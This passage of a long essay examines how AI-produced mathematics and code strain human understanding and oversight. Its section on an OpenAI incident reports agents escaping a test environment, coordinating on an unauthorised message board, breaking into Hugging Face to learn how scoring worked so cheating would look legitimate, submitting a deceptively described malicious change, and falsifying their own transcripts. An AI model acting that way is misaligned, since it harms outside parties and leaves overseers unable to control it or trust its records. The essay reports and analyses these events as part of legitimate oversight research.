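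The Yang–Mills proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, a physicist who helped write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that Balaban's programme had no obvious fatal obstacle but was very complicated. He believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. If so, the field had the ideas it needed but too few people to work on them. Gorenstein found enough people to share the work of classifying the finite simple groups, but apparently nobody did the same for Balaban's programme.

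If a team of ten had produced the proof, ten people would also know how it works. Witten calls OpenAI's result a very important milestone, though he doubts that it will change how physicists work. He expects more from a solution to the mass gap, which might help explain why quarks bind into protons and neutrons. He guesses that a solution is far off, because there is no earlier work like Balaban's to build on. Someone who wanted to try would probably want to know how the first half works, which they couldn't learn from a certificate that it is true.

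### What mathematicians asked for

Mathematicians began to organise before most of this happened. In September 2025 about 60 people, among them historians, philosophers and computer scientists, met in Leiden to discuss machines in mathematics. A smaller group then spent eight months writing the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which appeared in June with the International Mathematical Union's endorsement. More than 3,000 people have signed it. Journal editors were by June receiving more AI-written proofs than they could vet, according to Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*.

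The declaration starts from the view that a proof should give both certainty and an understanding of why its conclusion is true. It holds human authors alone responsible for the correctness of what they publish, however much AI they used. For results from automated methods, it suggests requirements such as a human description of the central arguments, formal verification where appropriate, and outside review before submission. Four months before Bastounis and colleagues published their examples, it also warned that formal proofs can mislead when the computer's version of a concept differs from the human one.

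Not everyone who shares these worries signed the Leiden Declaration. Gowers attended the Leiden workshop but did not sign, and he explains in *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration* that disagreement was not his main reason. In *The Leiden Declaration*, Bachman argues that the document protects the culture of mathematics more than its values. He would rather see mathematicians change that culture by recognizing human contributions in new ways and developing new ways to evaluate machine-generated results.

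Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 27 Fields medallists published an open letter, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. El Comercio's *OpenAI reúne a un grupo de matemáticos de élite* reports that they objected to AI companies using open problems to measure their models. They also complained that the company had left no time to write the work up properly. About 8,000 mathematicians have endorsed the letter.

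OpenAI responded by approaching several mathematicians about an advisory board, but the mathematicians preferred to set up an independent one, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its nine members include Gowers, Witten and Martin Hairer, another Fields medallist. They take no payment from AI companies and can publish any advice they like, but they have no power over what companies do. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) accepts that companies may ignore the group or use it for publicity. He joined because he thought mathematicians could hardly complain about how companies release results if mathematicians refused to tell them how to do it better.

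The group asked mathematicians for their views and received more than 600 replies. On 29 September it published its recommendations, AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). The first is that companies stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. The group then recalls a norm that most mathematicians had never needed to write down, that anyone who puts their name on a paper should understand its argument, have verified it themselves, and take full responsibility for it. Mathematicians who do important work also travel to give talks and answer questions, and much of the understanding spreads this way.

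OpenAI offers part of this. It takes responsibility for correctness by repairing or withdrawing manuscripts that turn out to be wrong. But a company can withdraw a paper that nobody there can explain. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions in the October release were so specialised that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them, and suspected that the model had generated them. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this. In Hardwig's terms, there may be nobody at the first link of the chain to ask about such a result.

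In *A Modest Proposal*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit (2026) argues for another remedy, which is for companies to document how their systems reached a result, much as experimental scientists describe their equipment. One of his readers objected that a proof which a computer can check is already more reproducible than most mathematics, and that nobody asks human authors where their ideas came from. The objection seems right about checking whether a proof is correct, but Woit answered that mathematicians need the details to understand the new tools and decide how to use them. With the October manuscripts, OpenAI released summaries of some of the model's reasoning, but not the prompts.

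OpenAI said it had drawn on AGMAI's advice for the October release, though the group did not endorse the findings. The Association for Human Mathematics went further than AGMAI and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. It called publishing more than 700 files at once a display of power, not scholarship. A boycott might give mathematicians more influence over how companies behave, but it would also remove some of the people best able to find the errors in those files.

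### Who will read the proofs

In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the mathematician David Bessis imagined someone casually tweeting that they had proved a big result while cooking pasta, and asked what incentive anyone else would have to make sense of the messy proof. Better release rules would not solve this problem. Lean code doesn't make the proof much easier to understand, because it is long, pedantic and unlike the proofs people write for one another.

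Strevens's account of scientific credit suggests that people will have little incentive to work out why a theorem is true once an AI system has proved it. Someone who spends a year doing so gets little credit by the usual standards. The second-generation proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which didn't involve AI, struggled to attract people for much the same reason.

The unit distance result gives some grounds for hope. Mathematicians chose to study it because they could use its ideas to prove their own theorems, which earned them ordinary credit. But it was one result, and several of the best people in the field studied it. They can't do that for 372 families of results, most of which probably won't lead to such interesting work.

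OpenAI says it hopes mathematicians will engage deeply with the results, and has promised to pay for workshops, conferences and special programmes, but has given no dates. This could give established mathematicians time to study a few of the most important proofs. Students have more to lose, because a doctoral student usually needs a new theorem to graduate, and Lee worries that an ambitious AI user may reach students' results first. If universities accepted a clear human explanation of an AI-written proof as a thesis, some of the people who learned to explain these results might still be there in thirty years to answer questions about them.

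## Software teams whose code is written by AI

Software has to keep changing, because users want new features and faults turn up, so somebody must understand a program well enough to alter it safely. A theorem, by contrast, stays proved even if everyone who understood the proof retires. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main thing programmers produce is their understanding of the program. He called this a theory of the program, held in the programmers' heads, and thought the code and documentation were secondary.

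Naur took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. *Programming as Theory Building* uses it for the knowledge that lets someone do a thing and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer with a theory of a payroll program, for instance, knows why it calculates overtime separately and where a new tax rule would fit.

His main example involves two teams. Group A had written a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions a computer can run. Group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. Group B was highly motivated and had the full code, the documentation and advice from group A. But several major plans it sent to group A for review made no use of compiler features that the documentation discussed at length, and instead proposed patches that would have destroyed the design's "power and simplicity". Group A's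 members saw this at once and suggested simple solutions that used the existing structure.

Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's help. About ten years on, the compiler's original structure was still visible, but a mass of additions had made that structure useless. Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. The program may keep running for years, and people discover the problem only when they need a change that nobody can make sensibly.

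This is one anecdote, and group B may simply have been less skilled. Still, the mathematicians who worry about losing the proof of the classification of finite simple groups have a similar problem, since few people understand it despite thousands of published pages. If AI writes a program from the start, there may never be a team like group A that understands the program from having written it.

### What reviewers learn

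In most software teams, a programmer who wants to change the shared code submits the change as a pull request. A colleague reads it, perhaps asks for improvements, and approves it before the programmer merges it into the main program. Code review catches bugs, and earlier researchers also saw it as a way to spread knowledge, as He, Agarwal and colleagues note in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026).

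Suppose a programmer makes an online shop retry a card payment when the bank doesn't answer within ten seconds. The reviewer asks what happens if the bank took the money but its reply got lost, so the programmer adds a check for this. Two people now know that the shop retries payments and why the check is there. If customers complain about double charges while the programmer is on holiday, the reviewer knows where to look. If AIs had written and reviewed the code, they might have added the same check and made the shop just as safe that day, but nobody on the team would have learned about the retries or the check.

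### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company set no limit on spending on AI coding tools. A study by He and colleagues used the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and accounted for company-wide trends using colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months.

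The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as AI-authored. AI probably didn't cause the whole increase. The researchers' main estimate is that it raised a developer's output by about 46 percent at April 2026 levels of use, and some other methods gave smaller effects. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

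The company's total number of pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. People also wrote comments on a smaller share, 21 percent compared with 39 percent before. Applying these percentages to the growth in volume gives a rough idea of how much people were looking at:

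| Pull requests, for every 100 in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 310 |
| At least one person reviewed it | 89 | 211 |
| A reviewer wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more code than before, but the number of changes that no colleague reviewed rose about ninefold. When AI wrote the code, the developer who submitted it may not have read it closely either.

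The usual signs of trouble did not appear. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91 to 85 percent, and the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. After merging AI-authored code, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. Reviewers also seem to have taken AI-authored changes seriously, since they wrote about 9 percent more comments on them than on comparable changes and took about 20 percent longer to finish reviewing them.

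He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that their measures miss outages, many defects, and how hard the code will be to maintain. Group B's patches might have done well on the same measures, because a patch can work correctly and still make the next change harder. Another company might gain less, because this one was unusually keen on AI and had a lot of new code, and its developers chose when to start using the tools.

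Most of these changes were short enough for a colleague to follow. The reviewers lacked time more than expertise, unlike the physicists who could not claim to understand the Yang–Mills proof. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the volume of AI's output may overwhelm human oversight long before the work gets too difficult for experts.

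### Claude reviewing Claude

The AI company Anthropic has gone further than the company in that study. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, based on a count of the lines Anthropic could trace to Claude. Anthropic sells Claude to programmers, so it has an interest in reporting a high number. It also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

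Anthropic's engineers now mostly direct and review the work. An automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they can merge. Anthropic tested this tool on past changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, the chatbot's website. Strong human engineers had missed those bugs. But Claude may be worse at finding faults in code that Claude wrote, since Goel and colleagues found that AI judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own.

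Anthropic does not say how many changes a person also reads, but it says human review has become a bottleneck. Many of its staff think Claude's code is now about as good as human code. Anthropic's standard for good code includes being clear enough for another engineer to build on. Clear code is easier to learn from, but someone still has to read it.

One Anthropic employee said that "there are days where everything breaks and I don't understand why". Bodkin and colleagues quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying he barely looks at raw code any more. These are only two people's remarks, but both work at companies whose products many others now rely on to write software.

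### Learning a library with AI help

Reviewing code takes skill, which programmers have mostly gained by writing code and fixing their own mistakes. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised experiment to test whether AI help interferes with this learning. They recruited 52 programmers who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made Python code for running several tasks at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. Half could use an AI assistant based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which could write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz about Trio without AI.

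The AI group averaged about 50 percent on the quiz and the other group about 65 percent, a difference of 4.15 points out of 27. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about debugging, or finding and diagnosing errors. During the task, the typical programmer without AI had run into three errors and had to work out what was wrong, while the typical AI user had run into one. People who oversee AI-written code particularly need debugging skills, because without them they may notice that a program has failed but be unable to find out why.

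Some people used AI and still learned a lot. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI users' screens and identified six ways of working:

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Relied on it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
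| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The people who asked only about concepts did about as well on the quiz as those without AI, and were no slower. The group with the highest score had only two people, so the result could easily be luck. Participants also chose how to use the assistant, and those who were keener to learn may have asked better questions. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, says in its summary of the experiment that the analysis does not show these habits caused the differences.

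The experiment tested what people had learned about one library immediately after they had used it for about an hour. Professional programmers might catch up over months of work, or they might fall further behind, since newer AI tools can write whole programs with hardly any human involvement. Shen and Tamkin expect such tools to reduce learning more than their chat assistant did, but they didn't test this.

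### Doctors who got used to AI

People who already have a skill might lose it if AI does part of the work. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced such software to see how well doctors there found adenomas when it was switched off.

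*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a comparison of colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 procedures before and 22.4 percent of 648 after. The true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

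The researchers only compared two periods, so something other than AI may have changed between them. For example, the patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre UK that there were several reasons to be cautious about blaming AI alone. Science Media Centre Spain republished the comment in *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

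A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across in 28.3 percent of procedures before using AI and 27.2 percent afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI, then fell to 36.3 percent without it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant difference between the first and last stages for either group. They may have missed a modest loss, since the experienced doctors' results are compatible with anything from a 24 percent fall in the odds of finding such a polyp to a 12 percent rise.

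The two studies used different measures, and neither randomly assigned doctors to use AI, so it is unclear whether the software weakens this skill. They may also be weak evidence about programming. A doctor using the software still steers the camera and looks at every image, while a programmer who hands a task to AI may stop doing it altogether.

### Help with code nobody remembers

AI may also give teams back some of the understanding they have lost. Group B overlooked features that the compiler's documentation described at length. An AI system that had read all the documentation could well have pointed them out, and would still have been available when group A was not. New employees can ask AI about unfamiliar code without interrupting a colleague, and AI can write the documentation that programmers tend to put off. Programmers surveyed for *The Evolution of Information Seeking in Software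 Development* (2024) liked learning new technologies faster with AI, though many worried about gaps in their knowledge and about relying on AI too much.

AI can also repair code that a team might never have taken the time to understand. According to Anthropic, Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one type of error by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, partly because people struggle to keep so much unfamiliar code in mind.

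Code that people write with AI may not be unusually hard for others to take over, either. He and colleagues cite *Echoes of AI* (2026), a controlled experiment by Markus Borg and colleagues in which programmers developed code that other people had written with AI help. The experiment found no sign that this code was harder to maintain. The programmers' situation was close to group B's, and the result counts against the most pessimistic reading of Naur. But people had helped to write the code, so the result may not apply to programs that AI writes alone.

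AI can explain what code does better than it can explain why someone wrote it that way. If nobody recorded the reason, an AI system may offer a convincing guess. Teams could avoid some of this guessing by keeping the instructions they gave the AI and its notes on the work, which might be a fuller record than most human programmers leave. In He and colleagues' study, AI raised developers' output by 44 percent in code collections started since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older ones, and the smaller increase could have been due to chance. The newer code also used more modern technology, but the difference suggests AI had not yet made old code easy to work on.

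### Testing whether a team still understands its code

Few researchers have tested directly whether teams can still explain and repair what AI builds for them. One explanation, from *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), is that experiments can measure what people learn only on a small scale, while companies' usage records cover huge numbers of people but don't measure learning. For example, He and colleagues could count every pull request at their company, but they could not tell from the records how many developers would be able to fix its software without AI.

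Bodkin and colleagues found that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code had grown while people wrote fewer review comments per line. They also examined what Anthropic and OpenAI publish about automating their research, and found no measure of whether staff understand the results. To their knowledge, no published scheme for checking advanced AI development requires such understanding for the work to continue.

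One proposal is a comprehension audit, which would test whether a team understands its own work. An independent auditor would pick an important piece of work, such as a change to how a company trains its models, and question the people responsible for it, who would have to answer without AI. It would be like a doctoral student's oral exam, but for the whole team together. No single person would need to understand everything, but somebody would have to understand each key part. The team would need to understand the design and the code's behavior thoroughly, but would not have to explain things about AI models that nobody in the field can explain. A team that failed would have to stop that work, and any release that depended on it, until it had fixed the problem. After repeated failures, it would lose its authority to release anything.

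No company appears to have tried such audits yet. A team might cram for one with AI's help, though it would at least learn something. Auditors would need to understand the work well enough to recognise a bad answer, and AI companies already employ many of the people who could do this.

Asking for explanations may not be enough, because people can often describe a system they couldn't repair. An auditor could also put a fault into a copy of the software, much as the *BMJ* planted errors in papers, and see whether the team could find and fix it without AI. The fault should sometimes involve parts that different people look after, because an auditor who asked each Boeing specialist only about their own part of the 737 MAX might have heard good answers from all of them.

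## The outside investigation of OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its AI agents, which are models that can operate a computer by themselves. The agents got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. On 26 August OpenAI published a report on what happened. METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study the risks of advanced AI, published another the same day.

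### Who noticed what

People at OpenAI saw pieces of the problem weeks before the attack, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. These dates come from the technical report by OpenAI and from a shorter account, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026):

| Date | Who noticed | What they noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team | An agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet | The accounts do not say |
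| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call responders | Agents in a hacking test using such a board | Advised that nobody needed to stop the test |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security responders | Agents had taken control of an internal service | Rebuilt the service; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An intrusion into its own systems | Disclosed it publicly |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security staff, after an automatic alert | Unusual activity inside OpenAI | Began an investigation |
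| 20 July | Both companies | The same stolen credentials in both investigations | OpenAI blocked the test, and disclosed its role the next day |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The company accepts that, with hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or see why the agents' communication mattered. As at Boeing, some people in the company knew about part of the danger, but the decision-makers did not.

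OpenAI and Hugging Face connected the agents to the attack by comparing evidence. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, in which it had also found the name of an OpenAI server. By then, OpenAI had gone a week without knowing what its agents had done (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

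OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. In June, the on-call staff let the test run. The new rule lets people stop an AI system before they understand what it is doing, which seems the right order when the system works much faster than they do.

OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring, which examines agents' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but it has improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so catching the same incident again is a fairly easy test.

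### Six days at OpenAI

The security company CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's findings, but as an expert assisting OpenAI's lawyers. Hugging Face investigated its own systems and published its own account in July. Only three outsiders studied the agents' behaviour at length: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits.

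METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned, and whether they hid what they were doing. The investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and could ask for data, but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not query the internal model behind about 95 percent of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers.

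METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. In return, the investigators could say at the top of the report whether the removals mattered. They wrote that, apart from removals noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

METR's investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They acknowledge that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. Investigators with a legal right of access would have had less reason to worry about this.

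### Checking that the evidence was complete

About 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. To learn why an agent sent a message, the investigators needed its transcript, a record of its actions and reasoning. OpenAI first gave them about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more. It had picked these by searching for signs of the intrusion.

The investigators tested whether their selection of transcripts was good enough by drawing 100 messages at random and looking in the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen concerned the attack, but the investigators found the agent responsible for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the activity.

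OpenAI then invited the team back and gave it 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had. This time OpenAI had found the transcripts with a simple search for every agent that had used the board. In a new random sample of 100 messages, the team traced 93 to the exact action that sent them and another six to a particular agent.

The investigators learned only on their third visit, from the larger set, that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. They found at least 96 falsified transcripts, more than 7 percent of the total, although every case they saw was a small and obvious experiment. OpenAI had also copied the message board only after agents gained enough access to alter it. METR thinks that agents probably didn't alter it, but can't rule it out.

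The sample showed that the evidence was nearly complete, but it would probably have missed a handful of messages about a plan to deceive people, just as random checks tend to miss a single flaw in a long argument. The investigators therefore had to search everything for particular kinds of behaviour.

### An AI model as the main reader

Three people could not have read all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts. Models process text in chunks called tokens, each about three quarters of a word. If the transcripts averaged a million tokens, one person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 30 years to read them, and many were several million tokens long.

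The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. They had it search all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or trying to warn them, and rate the examples it found. Other copies of Sol studied these examples and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators read many messages and parts of transcripts themselves, but Sol had usually chosen the parts. They ran out of time to read much of the analysis for several of the searches.

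Sol made mistakes, and the investigators did not notice some of them for a while. It left a large amount of data out of a draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most such errors.

Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another copy of Sol to review the case, it replied that the first copy might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, since other agents had approved it.

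Sol was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators never caught it lying to them, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had. A second reading by another company's model might have helped, though models from different companies make many of the same errors.

METR says the investigation would have been completely infeasible without AI in the time available. But a group that relies on AI to choose what it reads can miss things even if every member is an expert. Here the experts understood the methods and knew their weaknesses, so readers can tell how much to trust each finding.

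### Where the two reports agree

Both reports say that OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart but that they began working together on the message board. Many had tasks they could not solve as intended, so they looked for ways to cheat. METR estimates that about 700 joined the attack. By then the agents had a way to produce the answers, but they thought the scoring system would check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

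The reports differ somewhat on the purpose of the attack. OpenAI's technical report describes it as an attempt to find or steal solutions. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked so they could make their cheating look legitimate. OpenAI's shorter account also discusses the scoring, so this may be a difference of emphasis. The purpose still matters for prevention, because hiding the solutions better would do little to stop agents that already have them.

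The reports' agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two inquiries had been separate, because OpenAI supplied METR's data and METR's work informed OpenAI's report. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out and had no mandate to confirm its claims.

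METR did not investigate whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, how training had produced it, or whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. Forlini notes that OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt it gave the agents. The agreed questions also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the incident, so the investigators could not examine why the people who saw the message board in May and June did not get the tests stopped. OpenAI says it is still reviewing this. That may be the most useful question to answer for anyone who hopes institutions can oversee AI, and an experienced accident investigator could make progress on it without being an expert on AI models.

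### Who would do this regularly

According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders should be inside companies before anything goes wrong. Evaluators have often tested only the finished version of a model, shortly before its release. Such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the main model involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

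Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had earlier shared non-public information with METR, an outside evaluator, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

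In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI went further and promised to host embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR had begun to receive this access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but judges that the arrangement provides less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

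Governments employ or appoint other experts:

| Overseers | Who employs the experts | What they may see |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators at Anthropic | METR, SecureBio and Accenture | Much of what an employee can see, in METR's case |
| Assessors at OpenAI | Four outside organisations | What their agreements with OpenAI allow |
| UK AI Security Institute | The British government | What companies agree to share |
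| EU AI Office | The European Commission | Documents and models it requests under the EU's AI Act |
| The EU's scientific panel | Mostly universities and other outside employers | What the AI Office obtains and passes on |

The independent experts on the EU's panel can warn the AI Office about dangerous models and help evaluate them. Illinois will require audits from 2028, but most of the other arrangements depend on a company's consent.

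Even a willing company may struggle to find independent evaluators. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation, and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR has fewer conflicts of this kind, but it works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a blind spot in its methods could affect the oversight of both.

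There are also very few evaluators. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says METR's team at Anthropic has six people and argues that they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. His figure may be wrong, but the investigation at OpenAI had only three people, who could not read all the analysis they had commissioned.

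Evaluators also need employees to speak freely, because they can't follow up on concerns they never hear about. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders.

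Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that evaluators' findings must influence decisions about development. Apollo proposes that evaluators test specific safety claims made by a company and publish the results. This would suit a small team, which could concentrate on the most important claims. But a company could draw attention away from some risks by making no claims about them, unless evaluators could add their own.

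### Overseers who no longer do the work

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that AI can weaken oversight even when it performs well, because people who hand work to it lose the practice they need to notice its mistakes. A lawyer who spends two years checking contracts drafted by AI may become worse at noticing what a contract leaves out.

The article adds that people tend to trust a system that is usually right. It cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots made errors about 55 percent of the time when an automated system misled them, even though they had the information to catch the fault. It recommends that overseers regularly work without AI, as pilots practise flying by hand, and that regulators ask overseers to show that they can overrule the system.

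Loss of practice is a plausible danger, but the studies of colonoscopy gave mixed evidence about how quickly it happens. At OpenAI, though, the main difficulty was that METR's investigators had far too much to read. They were skilled enough to notice when Sol's analysis was poor. Practising without AI would keep such people competent but wouldn't give them more time. According to the article, the EU's AI Office must also draw much of its expertise from the companies it regulates. If those companies' researchers get less practice, regulators will have fewer capable people to hire.

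The AI companies are already handing some of this research over to AI systems. In August 2026 Anthropic described automated alignment researchers, AI systems that do research on making AI safe. The next month it reported that Claude had "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, and people still supervised the work Claude led. So we can't tell from the figure how many people could still explain the research or find a mistake in it.

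Automated safety research could be very valuable, since there are too few human researchers and AI systems may find dangers that people would miss. But if AI also produces the overseers' methods, a mistake in those methods might go unnoticed for the same reason as a mistake in the system they are meant to check. Somebody outside the process needs to understand at least how the methods can fail, as METR's investigators did with Sol.

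### Institutions that need fewer people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that institutions would keep such people if AI could do their jobs more cheaply. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. A company that mistreats its workers may lose them, and a government needs its citizens to pay taxes and carry out its orders. If AI takes over most of this work, people would lose much of the influence that being needed gives them, even if no AI system rebels and no company intends the result.

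The argument applies directly to overseers. A company that needs its researchers has to listen when they object, because they might leave and take their knowledge with them. If AI can replace them, the company has less reason to listen. Competition makes it hard for one company to hold back. Companies that grow rich from AI may also gain more influence over the laws that govern it.

One reply is that institutions often serve people whose work they don't need. Governments pay pensions to people who retired decades ago, because pensioners can vote and courts enforce their rights. People could likewise stay in charge as voters and owners while AI did nearly all the work. AI advisers could help them see what companies and governments were doing.

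That seems possible, but pensioners live in societies that still depend on the work of their children and neighbours, who expect pensions of their own. Nobody has seen how well people's rights are protected when institutions need hardly anyone's work. The reply also depends on people being able to tell when an institution has stopped serving them, which requires some of the understanding they might be losing.

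Laws can create a need for people where the market would not. A law requiring comprehension audits, for example, would give AI companies a reason to keep employing people who could pass them.

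## Whether an AI system can be one of the experts a community relies on

Everyone in Hardwig's five-person chain relies on colleagues whose work they can't check. If that is reasonable, it might be just as reasonable to rely on an AI system that does one colleague's job better. An institution could then treat the system as one more specialist. The hope that institutions could oversee very capable AI as they oversee experts depends largely on this comparison.

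### AlphaFold and the case for relying on AI

Koskinen (2023) argues in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* that AI raises a new problem for trust in science. On a widely held view, scientists who depend on work they can't follow need to trust the people behind it, and they can trust only people who can answer for what they do. Many AI systems are opaque, meaning that nobody can follow how they get from a question to an answer. If so, nobody can vouch for everything such a system learned in training.

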